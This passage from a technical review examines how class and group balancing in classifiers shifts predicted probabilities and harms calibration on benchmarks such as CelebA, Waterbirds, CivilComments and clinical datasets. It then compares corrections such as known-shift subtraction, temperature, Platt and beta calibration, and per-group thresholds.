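1. Within each group, inputs look the same in training and deployment. A new scanner or a milder form of the disease would break this. Asiaee and Aryan confirmed on simulated data that error rates within demographic groups stay stable when only the class proportions change, but they built the data to meet this condition. Sun and colleagues note that it becomes more plausible as $a$ covers more of the factors that vary.
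2. The input reveals its shortcut value. This is reasonable for a bird over water or land. If a photograph gives no clue to gender, and the evidence about hair is the same for either, group balancing shifts it by 1.74, the class-balancing figure. Other ambiguous images fall in between.
3. Every group has some examples in each mix. The formula breaks down for skin lesions if no malignant one has a coloured patch, since the logarithm of zero is not finite.
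4. The model learns the probabilities of its balanced training mix.

For class balancing, the group mix within each class must also stay the same. Methods such as AFR that weight examples by their predicted probability break the first condition, because the weights change which images are typical of a group. The shift these methods cause therefore varies from image to image.

The fourth condition often fails in large networks, because reweighting can lose its effect once a network fits every training image. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to that point on CelebA, ERM and Group DRO had almost the same average test accuracy, 94.8% and 94.7%. With a strong L2 penalty, average accuracy was 95.8% for ERM and 93.5% for Group DRO. This gap is consistent with the Group DRO model having moved towards the balanced mix and lost accuracy on common cases.

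Weights can also lose part of their effect in a last-layer refit. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analysed two normally distributed classes and a linear classifier with squared loss. Let $\pi_+$ be the rarer class's share, $\pi_-$ the other's, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rarer class that equalises the two error rates is

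$$\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}+\left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+}-1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+-\delta}.$$

With a 20% minority and five examples per feature, the weight needed is 7 instead of the usual 4. With 2.5 examples per feature or fewer, no finite weight is enough. The usual weight therefore moves the boundary less than Bayes' rule predicts when data are scarce. Stromberg and colleagues also found that smaller refit sets needed larger weights when they refitted the last layer of a ResNet-34 to recognise straight hair in CelebA photographs. They studied error rates and not calibration, but their result is a reason to measure the shift on held-out data instead of calculating it from the counts.

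### Telling the shift from overconfidence

Balancing can also make a model overconfident, because training then depends on few examples or on a few heavily weighted ones. Once the model has memorised them, it can keep lowering its loss by increasing the magnitude of all its log-odds, which pushes its probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than the evidence justifies.

Overconfidence of this kind multiplies the log-odds, whereas a change of mix adds to them. More examples or stronger regularisation can reduce the overconfidence but do not remove the shift caused by the change of mix. Elkan describes an older case of overconfidence in naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats related features as independent. Its probabilities are usually too extreme, though it tends to rank examples correctly.

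A reliability diagram can separate the two errors. It groups predictions into bins by the predicted probability of the positive class and plots the share of positives in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The table shows the values such a diagram would plot for the two CelebA shifts and for a model whose only fault is that its log-odds are twice what they should be.

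| Predicted probability of "blond" | Observed, men, shift of 3.88 | Observed, women, shift of 1.14 | Observed, log-odds doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 3% | 25% |
| 50% | 2% | 24% | 50% |
| 90% | 16% | 74% | 75% |
| 99% | 67% | 97% | 91% |

A positive shift puts the whole curve below the diagonal. Doubling the log-odds gives a curve that crosses the diagonal at 50%, with fewer positives than predicted above that point and more below it. The women's shift and overconfidence therefore look alike in the 90% row, and the 10% row is needed to tell them apart. Neither a diagram of only the model's confidence in its predicted class nor a single ECE figure shows the difference.

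Each shortcut value needs its own reliability diagram. A pooled diagram combines men and women who have the same predicted probability but very different true rates, so its curve lies somewhere between theirs. On Waterbirds, ERM's calibration errors on land and water backgrounds have opposite signs and could largely cancel in a pooled diagram.

With limited data, a straight line on the log-odds scale is more stable than many bins:

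$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{observed})=\alpha\,\operatorname{logit}(\text{predicted})+\beta.$$

A pure shift gives $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=-\text{shift}(a)$. Pure overconfidence gives $\alpha<1$ and $\beta=0$, with $\alpha=0.5$ in the doubled case. Real models often show both. If $\beta$ for men in CelebA is close to −3.88, the change of mix explains it. A value much closer to zero suggests that the weights had lost some of their effect.

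Another check is to repeat the diagram on held-out data resampled to match the balanced training mix. Miscalibration that comes only from the shift disappears on this data, but overconfidence remains. The check requires images that neither training stage used, and rare groups limit its precision. CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men, and none would be available if a DFR refit had already used them.

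## Measured costs in calibration, precision and average accuracy

If the shift formula holds for real networks, balancing should do the most harm when the test mix resembles the unbalanced training mix, and little harm when the test mix is close to balanced. Yang and colleagues published enough measurements to check this. Their benchmark drew on more than 10,000 trained models and reports precision, AUROC and ECE as well as accuracy.

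### Four benchmarks, five measures

For each method and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings and reran the best one with three seeds. The table shows their results with full group labels, so weighting and balanced sampling work by group. For these results, they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set to find the best each method could reach, which makes the worst-group figures optimistic for all four methods. "Worst precision" is the lower of the two classes' precisions, and average accuracy is measured on the test set without reweighting the groups. ECE is in percentage points and the other measures are in percent.

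| Benchmark | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Worst precision | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 69.1 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 91.0 | 12.9 |
| | Weighting | 86.9 | 91.8 | 77.5 | 95.8 | 7.0 |
| | Balanced sampling | 77.7 | 89.4 | 72.1 | 95.2 | 8.0 |
| | DFR | 91.0 | 92.3 | 77.5 | 97.4 | 7.1 |
| CelebA | ERM | 62.6 | 95.1 | 76.4 | 98.4 | 3.3 |
| | Weighting | 89.7 | 91.9 | 63.2 | 98.0 | 7.9 |
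| | Balanced sampling | 87.4 | 92.0 | 63.6 | 98.1 | 7.4 |
| | DFR | 90.4 | 91.9 | 63.2 | 97.9 | 8.9 |
| CivilComments | ERM | 63.7 | 85.4 | 57.8 | 90.0 | 8.1 |
| | Weighting | 72.5 | 82.5 | 50.8 | 89.5 | 12.0 |
| | Balanced sampling | 73.3 | 82.2 | 50.2 | 89.3 | 12.2 |
| | DFR | 69.6 | 83.3 | 52.3 | 89.5 | 16.6 |
| MultiNLI | ERM | 66.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 93.6 | 8.1 |
| | Weighting | 68.8 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 93.5 | 8.1 |
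| | Balanced sampling | 72.3 | 77.2 | 70.7 | 90.9 | 10.8 |
| | DFR | 68.5 | 81.7 | 75.6 | 93.2 | 8.8 |

On CelebA, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 27.8 points, but average accuracy fell by 3.2 points, precision fell by 13.2 points and ECE nearly tripled. AUROC fell by only half a point, so the network ranked photographs almost as well as before. CivilComments shows the same pattern with a smaller gain, as worst-group accuracy rose by 5.9 points and ECE doubled. On Waterbirds every measure improved, and on MultiNLI weighting and DFR made little difference.

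The test mixes can explain these differences. The formula predicts a large shift for balanced models on CelebA and CivilComments, a larger shift for ERM than for balanced models on Waterbirds, and little shift for either on MultiNLI. This explanation is an inference from the group counts and the formula, and Yang and colleagues did not test it.

Balanced sampling on MultiNLI does not fit the explanation. It lost 3.7 points of average accuracy and 2.7 points of AUROC, which suggests that it worsened the ranking of the sentences as well as shifting the probabilities. The network may have memorised the 1,521 examples in the smallest group because they were drawn repeatedly.

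Yang and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off between worst-group accuracy and both precision and calibration. Their Waterbirds results contradict this as a general rule, since DFR had both the highest worst-group accuracy and much better precision and ECE than ERM. The trade-off does exist on test sets that resemble the training data, where it also affects model selection. Across all 12 datasets, stopping training at the lowest validation ECE gave the lowest worst-group accuracy of 14 stopping rules, 17.9 points below the ideal on average.

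### What CelebA's lost precision means in counts

In CelebA's test set, 13.3% of the people are blond. Given that share, a model's published average accuracy and class-balanced accuracy (the mean of the two classes' recalls) are enough to calculate its error rate for each class. The table applies these rates to 10,000 photographs, of which 1,333 show a blond person.

| | Blond people found | Others labelled blond | Precision |
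|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | about 1,214 | about 371 | 77% |
| DFR | about 1,263 | about 740 | 63% |

DFR finds 49 more blond people, roughly half of them men, and produces 369 more false positives. If every error of the same kind matters equally, DFR is worthwhile only when missing a blond person is at least 7.5 times as bad as wrongly labelling someone blond. A user who gives extra weight to the rare group would accept a lower ratio.

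The errors also go in the direction the formula predicts. DFR labels about 20% of the photographs as blond, compared with 16% for ERM and a true share of 13.3%.

### Rare classes without a shortcut

Two medical datasets from the same comparison show the effect of balancing when the classes are very unequal (only about a tenth of examples are positive in each) and the group attribute barely predicts the label. The CheXpert task is to identify chest X-rays with no sign of disease, with groups based on race and gender. In MIMICNotes, a small network predicts death from the words in a patient's first 48 hours of clinical notes, with gender as the attribute.

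| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Worst precision | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | ERM | 50.2 | 86.9 | 37.6 | 84.8 | 8.6 |
| | Weighting | 75.7 | 78.7 | 28.2 | 86.3 | 20.9 |
| | Balanced sampling | 75.3 | 79.0 | 28.4 | 85.7 | 20.1 |
| | DFR | 71.7 | 78.2 | 27.6 | 85.5 | 39.5 |
| MIMICNotes | ERM | 18.7 | 91.1 | 63.1 | 85.3 | 2.1 |
| | Weighting | 60.5 | 84.8 | 34.8 | 85.2 | 14.1 |
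| | Balanced sampling | 68.0 | 80.4 | 29.7 | 85.3 | 18.8 |
| | DFR | 6.7 | 43.1 | 7.3 | 84.5 | 40.1 |

On MIMICNotes, balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy by 49 points, but AUROC stayed at 85.3%, so the network separated the patients no better than before. It gave more of them a probability above 50%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 2.1 to 18.8 points. Lowering the decision threshold on the ERM model would also have put more patients above the threshold, without changing the model's ECE.

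These detailed results are safer to use than the benchmark's overview tables. The overview gives ERM's worst-group accuracy on MIMICNotes as 83.1%, but the detailed table gives 18.7%. An X-ray dataset has a similar mismatch, with 50.1% in the overview and 0.0% in the detailed table. The overview apparently uses a different measure for these two datasets, which also affects its averages over all 12.

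### Why DFR had the highest calibration error

DFR's ECE was about twice that of weighting on CheXpert and nearly three times that of weighting on MIMICNotes. Both methods balance the groups, so the change in group proportions cannot explain the difference. The likely cause is DFR's penalty on the size of the new last layer's weights.

A strong penalty pulls every log-odds towards zero, and so every probability towards 50%. If a tenth of the cases are positive and a model gives everyone a probability near 50%, it overestimates the risk by about 40 points on average. DFR's ECE was close to this, at 39.5 points on one dataset and 40.1 on the other. These values suggest that Yang and colleagues sorted predictions by the probability of the positive class. If they had used confidence in the predicted class, uniform underconfidence could have produced an ECE of at most 28.2 points on CheXpert,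 where accuracy was 78.2%, because two-class confidence is never below 50%.

The spread between seeds supports this reading. On MIMICNotes, DFR's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 19.8 points across three seeds, while the standard deviation of its AUROC rounded to 0.0. When nearly all predicted probabilities are close to 50%, a tiny change can move most patients across the threshold without changing their ranking.

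The same pull helped on Living17, a set of animal photographs in 17 classes. ERM classified only 28.2% of test images correctly and was so overconfident that its ECE was 53.5 points. DFR's accuracy was almost the same, at 29.0%, but its ECE was 3.4 points.

Choosing the penalty by worst-group accuracy cannot prevent this problem, because shrinking all the log-odds by the same factor doesn't change any decision. DFR's ECE in this benchmark therefore depends partly on how the researchers tuned it, and another implementation could be much better or worse calibrated. On CelebA, where DFR and weighting differed by only one point of ECE, the change of mix probably explains most of the error.

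### Shifts where balancing brings a cost but no gain

Yang and colleagues also tested whether balancing helps more in the last layer or in the rest of the network. They trained each part with ordinary sampling, balanced sampling or weighting, and averaged the results over datasets with the same main problem.

| Main problem in the dataset | Balancing the last layer: change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM | Balancing the features: change relative to ERM |
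|---|---|---|
| A shortcut | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| A rare class | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| A rare attribute value, such as few patients of one demographic group | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| An attribute value missing from the training data | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The third row may understate what balancing can do because Yang and colleagues report results without group labels unless they state otherwise. Without those labels, balancing works by class and cannot make a rare attribute value more common. With group labels, methods that train the whole network helped on MIMIC-CXR, an X-ray dataset with this problem. Worst-group accuracy was 71.6% with weighting and 74.4% with Group DRO, compared with 68.9% for ERM. DFR also scored 68.9%, and its ECE was 7.0 points, compared with 3.4 for ERM.

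The last row shows a worse result, on NICO++, a dataset of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings. Some combinations of object and setting appear only in the validation and test data, and reweighting cannot supply the missing training examples. DFR lowered worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 23.7% and average accuracy from 84.5% to 75.6%, while ECE rose from 10.4 to 19.4 points.

### Clinical risk models

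Logistic regression on a few variables tests the shift more cleanly, because the model cannot memorise its training data, which could otherwise remove the effect of balancing. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) estimated the probability that an ovarian tumour was malignant from the patient's age and two features of the tumour. The training set had 2,695 women, 518 of whom had a malignant tumour, and the test set had 674.

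They balanced the classes by subsampling, by upsampling and by SMOTE, which creates artificial examples between neighbouring members of the rare class. AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without balancing. They measured calibration by estimating the constant needed in a model's log-odds to make its predictions correct on average. Without balancing, this constant was 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. After balancing, it ranged from −1.32 to −1.50.

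The shift formula predicts −log(2,177/518) = −1.44, in the middle of that range. With a shift of this size, a woman whose true risk is 10% would receive an estimate of about 32%.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues also compared balancing with a change of threshold. At the usual 50% threshold, the uncorrected model found 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Lowering its threshold to 19.2%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave results similar to those of the balanced models at 50%. Across all of these versions, sensitivity was between 69% and 75% and specificity between 74% and 78%. The threshold provided the same benefit and left the probabilities intact.

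For a doctor, the overestimated risks lead to unnecessary treatment. The researchers measured this with net benefit,

$$\frac{TP-\frac{t}{1-t}\,FP}{N},$$

where $t$ is the risk above which the doctor would treat and $N$ is the number of patients. With $t=0.1$, one correct treatment is worth nine unnecessary ones. The balanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above, so treating nobody would have been better than following them.

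Subsampling did further harm by discarding data. The slope of the calibration line fell from 0.99 to 0.85, which indicates overconfidence in addition to the shift. In simulations with up to 24 predictors and event rates down to 1%, balancing never raised the median AUROC.

These results apply to class balancing when the test data have the same mix as the training data, and not to shortcuts whose relation to the label changes between training and test. They show that someone whose only problem is a rare class should try moving the decision threshold before balancing the data.

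### Tree ensembles

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) ran a similar comparison on random forests and gradient boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. In the five datasets, the larger class had between 1.9 and 70 times as many examples as the smaller one. Every comparison used five-fold cross-validation with ten seeds. The table gives averages over datasets, models and seeds, and the F1 scores are for the smaller class.

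| Training | ECE (points) | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 5.2 | 0.850 | 0.530 |
| Class weights | 5.8 | 0.861 | 0.533 |
| SMOTE | 6.1 | 0.867 | 0.546 |
| Upsampling | 6.4 | 0.863 | 0.545 |
| Subsampling | 18.6 | 0.839 | 0.555 |

Subsampling had the best F1 but by far the worst calibration. Upsampling and weighting harmed calibration much less, although in theory all three methods aim at the same balanced mix. Liu concludes that altering the data causes the harm, not rebalancing the objective.

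The logistic regressions are evidence against this as a general rule, because upsampling caused nearly as large a shift in them as subsampling did. A better explanation may be that weights have little effect on flexible models. The random forests grew their trees until each leaf held training examples of a single class, and duplicating an example or increasing its weight does not change the class of such a leaf. Weights similarly have little effect on large networks that fit every training example. Subsampling still has an effect because it changes which examples the trees can use.

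Subsampling raised ECE more on more imbalanced datasets. ECE rose from 2.2 to 12.3 points on a dataset with a ratio of 3.2 to 1, and from 0.8 to 39.5 on the one with a ratio of 70 to 1, which had only 34 positive cases. Liu attributes the second increase mainly to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples, because a forest trained on a random balanced sample of that size had almost the same ECE, 39.7.

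That control cannot separate the two causes, because the comparison sample was balanced too. The change in class proportions alone could explain the whole error. A classifier that learned only the class proportions from balanced data would give everyone a probability of 50%, when the true rate is 1.4%, so its ECE would be 48.6 points. A sample of 50 with the original proportions would contain about one positive case at most, so this dataset is too small to settle the question.

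### Calibration by identity group

All the figures so far pool the whole test set, so they cannot show whether a fix improves one group's probabilities while worsening another's. Apart from Kina and Petersen's small X-ray test, research on these fixes that reports calibration separately for each value of the shortcut seems rare. DFR's calibration in particular needs measuring this way.

Surana (2026) provides such a breakdown for three ways of training a whole network in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*. Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments from the Civil Comments data and tested it on 20,000. About 8% of comments were labelled toxic. Reweighting gave each combination of identity and label equal total weight, with each example's weight capped at 50. The table shows ECE in points. For reweighting and Group DRO,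 the ECE in each identity row is the reported gap plus the ECE for comments that mention no identity.

| Comments | Number in test set | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 13.4 |
| No identity mentioned | 18,217 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 11.8 |
| White | 276 | 8.7 | 25.7 | 13.5 |
| Black | 146 | 9.5 | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| Muslim | 247 | 7.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Jewish | 83 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 12.9 |
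| Gay or lesbian | 129 | 9.6 | 17.8 | 11.4 |
| Christian | 474 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 11.0 |
| Female | 566 | 3.9 | 9.4 | 12.5 |
| Male | 506 | 4.3 | 11.0 | 12.8 |

ERM's overall ECE was 1.3 points, but its error was several times as large in every identity group. Reweighting made calibration worse in all of these groups, most of all for comments mentioning white or black people. Group DRO nearly closed the gaps between groups, but mainly by raising the error on ordinary comments to the same level, so a small gap does not show that a model is well calibrated.

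Yang and colleagues also found a higher ECE for weighting and Group DRO than for ERM on CivilComments. The sizes of the increases are not comparable, because their ERM model started from an ECE of 8.1 points and their data contained about twice the share of toxic comments.

Reweighting and Group DRO also seem to have distorted the probabilities in different ways. For harmless comments that mention white people, ERM's average predicted probability of toxicity was 21.4%. Group DRO raised the average to 25.3% and moved most comments up, which resembles the shift from a change of mix. Reweighting lowered the average to 12.9% but gave 10.4% of these comments a probability above 90%, compared with 0.5% under ERM. This looks more like overconfidence, because most scores moved towards zero and a few moved close to one.

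In Surana's experiments, reweighting and Group DRO mostly shifted the scores of comments that mention identity groups relative to other comments, without making the network better at recognising toxicity within those groups. Surana measured how often a toxic comment with no identity mention scores higher than a harmless comment that mentions white people. This AUROC rose from 0.780 under ERM to 0.884 with reweighting and 0.866 with Group DRO. The AUROC for the reverse comparison, between toxic comments that mention white people and harmless ones with no identity mention, fell from 0.948 to 0.830 and 0.855, respectively. The ranking within each identity group did not change.

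Much of ERM's 14.4-point ECE on comments mentioning Jewish people could be noise. With 83 comments in 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 6 to 10 points by chance, depending on how its scores are spread. Reweighting's ECE of 25.7 points on 276 comments is too large to explain this way. The confidence intervals come from bootstrapping the test comments, so they do not include variation between training seeds.

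The overall figure for Group DRO is also doubtful. Comments with no identity mention make up 91% of the test set, so an overall ECE of 13.4 points would require an average of about 30 points on the other 9%, twice the highest value in that column. The paper's abstract gives an overall figure of 11.8 points.

Surana then tried temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by one number chosen on validation data. The best divisor was 1.0 for all three models, so ECE did not change. A single divisor cannot correct errors that differ between identities or remove a constant added to the log-odds. The identical optimum is still surprising for three such different models, and a coarse search may be part of the reason.

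The last test was abstention, in which the model passes its least confident predictions to a person. With ERM, handing over 30% of comments reduced the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. Reweighting gave a smaller improvement, and with Group DRO the error rate rose as the model handed over more comments. Surana attributes this failure to Group DRO's high ECE, but ECE alone cannot explain it, because abstention depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Group DRO must have given high confidence to many wrong predictions. On comments that mention white people, every model got at least 14% of the predictions it kept wrong, however many it handed over.

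## Correcting the probabilities after balancing

A balanced model can rank cases well even when its probabilities are wrong. A small calculation on its output can then correct them without retraining. Let $z$ be the model's log-odds for the positive class, $p$ the corresponding probability and $a$ the shortcut value. The table starts with the correction that needs the least data.

| Correction | New log-odds | Data needed | Error it can remove |
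|---|---|---|---|
| Known shift | $z-\text{shift}(a)$ | Group shares in the balanced and deployment mixes | A change of mix |
| Temperature scaling | $z/T$ | Labelled examples with the deployment mix | Log-odds that are all too large or too small by the same factor |
| Platt scaling | $\alpha z+\beta$ | The same | Such a factor, and a shift that is the same for every case |
| Beta calibration | $b_1\log p-b_2\log(1-p)+c$ | The same | Also distortions that differ between high and low probabilities |
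| Separate calibration | $\alpha_a z+\beta_a$ | The same, with shortcut labels | Factors and shifts that differ between shortcut values |

### Subtracting a known shift

Suppose a group-balanced CelebA model gives a man a 72% probability of being blond, and the deployment mix matches the training mix. Balancing raised his log-odds by the logarithm of the number of non-blond men per blond man. Subtracting it gives

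$$\log\frac{0.72}{0.28}-\log\frac{66{,}874}{1{,}387}=0.944-3.876\approx-2.93,$$

which is a probability of 5%. For a woman with the same 72%, the shift is only 1.14 and the corrected probability is 45%.

Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, write the correction for subsampling as

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\pi_0\,p}{1-p+\pi_0\,p},$$

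where $\pi_0$ is the share of negative examples that subsampling kept. This is the same as adding $\log\pi_0$ to the log-odds. Group subsampling keeps 2.07% of CelebA's non-blond men and all the blond ones, so the formula again turns 72% into 5%.

The correction needs no labelled calibration data, but it is accurate only if the assumed deployment mix is. If 4% of the men in deployment are blond instead of 2%, the man's probability should be about 10%. The correction also assumes that balancing had its full effect. If the weights lost their influence during training and the model already gives a correct 5%, subtracting 3.88 lowers it to 0.1%. The formula also failed to improve calibration after SMOTE in Liu's tree ensembles, because SMOTE's artificial examples change the rare class's features as well as its share of the data.

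### Why one temperature cannot remove a shift

Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by a positive number $T$, the value that minimises average log loss on labelled examples held out from training. A value above 1 moves probabilities towards 50%, which corrects the overconfidence that large networks often develop. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularised the method for neural networks and found that it was often the most effective as well as the simplest.

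Overfitting is unlikely because only the temperature $T$ is fitted, but it can still happen. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if the model classifies every calibration example correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero. A calibration set that is too small can therefore make an overconfident model even more confident. Requiring $T\ge 1$ prevents this.

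Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number $T$, which never changes their sign, so a prediction above 50% stays above 50%. The man in the example has log-odds of 0.94 and should have −2.93, which no temperature can achieve. For 1,000 such men, of whom 50 are blond, the best $T$ is infinitely large and gives each man a probability of 50%, ten times the true rate of 5%.

Mattei and Loureiro also prove a converse, that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the class scores that never changes the predicted class. A linear correction that removes a shift must therefore change some predicted classes.

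### Platt and beta calibration

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression that predicts the label from the model's output. Its input should be the log-odds, $z$, but many implementations use the probability, $p$. Phelps and colleagues proved that the version based on $p$ cannot correct a model that has learned the subsampled data perfectly.

For example, under the CelebA shift for men, predictions of 50%, 90% and 99% should become 2%, 16% and 67%. A logistic regression on $p$ that gets the first two right gives 23% for the third, because the correct log-odds are a straight line in $z$, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=-3.88$, rather than in $p$. Regressing on $p$ can be right for models that push probabilities towards 50% in one particular pattern. For other errors, Phelps and colleagues recommend replacing the straight line in $z$ with a smooth curve.

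Beta calibration, from *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017), adds one parameter to the straight line that Platt scaling fits on the log-odds. It weights $\log p$ by $b_1$ and $-\log(1-p)$ by $b_2$, so it can correct high and low probabilities by different amounts. When $b_1=b_2$ it is the same as Platt scaling, and when both equal 1 it only subtracts a constant from the log-odds. It can leave an already calibrated model unchanged. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function, is more flexible, but Kull and colleagues warn that it tends to overfit small datasets.

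All these fits calibrate the model to the group mix in the calibration data. After DFR, the most readily available labelled data are often the balanced held-out examples, but calibrating on those would keep the shift that balancing introduced. The new layer was also trained on them, so its errors on them are smaller than on new data. The calibration set should be separate and have the deployment mix. If its mix differs, each example can be weighted by its group's share in deployment divided by that group's share in the calibration set.

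Recalibration also cannot recover information that balancing destroyed. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of resampling research, cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which recalibration did not always repair the damage from balancing. This is possibly because discarding data can worsen the ranking, and a correction that always increases with $z$ cannot change the ranking. None of the 71 empirical studies in the review reported a calibration measure, so it is hard to say how often recalibration falls short.

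### One intercept or several

Class balancing raises every CelebA image's log-odds of "blond" by 1.74, so a single intercept of −1.74 undoes it. Group balancing raises the log-odds by 3.88 for men and 1.14 for women, so any single intercept leaves a gap of 2.73 between the genders.

The intercept that is right for women gives a corrected value of 45% to a man whose true probability is 5%, and the intercept that is right for men gives 1.6% to a woman whose true probability is 20%. A single intercept fitted to both groups falls between the two. It can make the average prediction equal the overall share of blond people and still overestimate the probabilities for men and underestimate them for women.

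Separate calibration fits a slope and an intercept for each shortcut value. Its precision depends on how many examples have the rarer label at that value. With 182 blond men, the number in CelebA's validation set, the intercept's standard error is at least 0.07. With eight, it is at least 0.35, and an error of that size changes a 5% estimate to 3.6% or 7%. With so few examples, it is safer to subtract the known shift first and fit one slope for everyone, unless the reliability diagrams clearly show that this is not enough.

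Calibrating each group separately and applying a known shift that depends on the group both require the shortcut value of every new case. A clinic may record whether a patient has a chest drain, and a second classifier can often detect an image's background. But if the shortcut is a demographic attribute, the user may not know it or may not be allowed to use it.

### Calibrated probabilities with separate thresholds

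Fully correcting the probabilities to the training mix also brings back the decisions that failed the minority group. At the corrected 5%, a 50% threshold classifies the man as not blond, so the model misses every blond man who scores like him, as a calibrated ERM model would. To exceed 50% after correction, a man needs a balanced score above 98%, and a woman needs one above 76%.

The solution is to report the corrected probabilities and choose the decision threshold separately. Thresholds of 2.0% for men and 24.2% for women reproduce the balanced model's decisions exactly. Applying these thresholds requires knowing the shortcut value at prediction time.

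A single threshold does not, and it may be what the user wants. With calibrated probabilities, the threshold that minimises expected cost is

$$t=\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}},$$

where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a missed positive. If a missed blond person costs nine times as much as a false positive, the threshold is 10% for men and women alike. Different thresholds make sense if the costs differ, or if the user wants to protect a group beyond what its expected costs justify. Equal precision across groups is a further aim that a common threshold does not guarantee. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the best decisions under that constraint from scores calibrated within each group.

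A user who wants balanced decisions but has no shortcut values at prediction time can keep two last layers on the same frozen network, since both layers get any information about the shortcut from the image. The balanced layer makes the decisions at a 50% threshold, and the original layer, recalibrated on data with the deployment mix, supplies the probabilities. The two outputs will sometimes seem to conflict, as when the decision is "blond" but the probability of blond is 5%, so anyone who sees both needs to know that the decision reflects a low threshold on that probability.

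Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, measured how well an ERM network can do when only its decision rule changes. They multiplied each class's score by a factor before choosing the largest. With two classes, multiplying the score for "blond" by $s$ is the same as lowering its threshold from 50% to $1/(1+s)$. They chose the factors that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels.

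They also tried separate factors for 20 clusters of similar images and separate factors for each shortcut value as estimated by a second classifier. The table gives means over three runs, with average accuracy on Waterbirds weighted by the training mix.

| Model and decision rule | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual rule | 34.5% | 95.5% | 76.3% | 97.2% |
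| ERM, one factor per class | 82.1% | 92.2% | 81.6% | 97.2% |
| ERM, factors per cluster | 87.2% | 91.5% | 89.3% | 94.1% |
| ERM, factors per estimated shortcut value | 88.5% | 92.8% | 89.3% | – |
| Group DRO, usual rule | 88.4% | 93.2% | 88.0% | 95.8% |

On CelebA, using a single threshold for all examples closed 48 points of the 54-point gap between ERM and Group DRO. This supports the suspicion that much of the benchmark's difficulty comes from the rare class. On Waterbirds, it closed less than half of the gap, because ERM's errors have opposite signs on the two backgrounds and a single threshold cannot correct both.

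The second classifier needed few labels. When Seo and Han trained it on 0.1% of CelebA's training images, about 163, it identified gender correctly 92.6% of the time, and worst-group accuracy was still 88.4%. Choosing the thresholds took more labels. With 1% of the validation set, which would contain about two blond men, a single factor per class gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 79.2% with a standard deviation of 10.3 points.

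Seo and Han acknowledge that their method does not change the network's reliance on the shortcut. They suggest that many training methods may also do little more than adjust predictions. Given their results, an ERM model with tuned thresholds is a useful baseline for judging any published gain, particularly on CelebA.

### Calibrating each shortcut group to the same disease rate

In September 2026, Kina and Petersen applied the same arithmetic in the opposite direction, to an ERM model. They argue that shortcut reliance is itself a form of calibration. If pneumothorax (collapsed lung) is common among patients with a chest drain and rare among the rest, ordinary training calibrates the model to the disease prevalence in each group. They define a group as all patients with the same shortcut value.

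Their remedy is to recalibrate both groups to one common prevalence, $\pi^*$. If $\pi_g$ is the prevalence in group $g$ and $r$ the model's predicted risk, the new risk $r'$ satisfies

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\pi^*\,(1-\pi_g)}{(1-\pi^*)\,\pi_g}.$$

The correction adds $\operatorname{logit}\pi^*-\operatorname{logit}\pi_g$ to the predicted log-odds. If the disease prevalence is 75% among patients with a drain and the target prevalence for both groups is 50%, a predicted risk of 75% becomes 50%. In the experiments, the correction was estimated instead of calculated, by fitting beta calibration separately for patients with and without a drain. The validation examples were weighted so that the disease was equally common in both groups.

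They built training sets from two collections of chest X-rays, CheXpert and SIIM-ACR, in which 75% of the images with a collapsed lung showed a drain, with the reverse pattern for healthy lungs. They ran each experiment ten times, and each test set had 100 images, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. The aligned AUROC measures how well a model separates diseased patients with a drain from healthy patients without one, a task where the shortcut helps. The misaligned AUROC does the same for diseased patients without a drain and healthy patients with one, where the shortcut misleads. The fairness score is the harmonic mean of the two. The table gives the CheXpert results for a fully trained DenseNet and two frozen medical encoders.

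| Network | Method | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | ERM | 0.995 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| | ERM, recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| | DFR | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| | DFR, recalibrated | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
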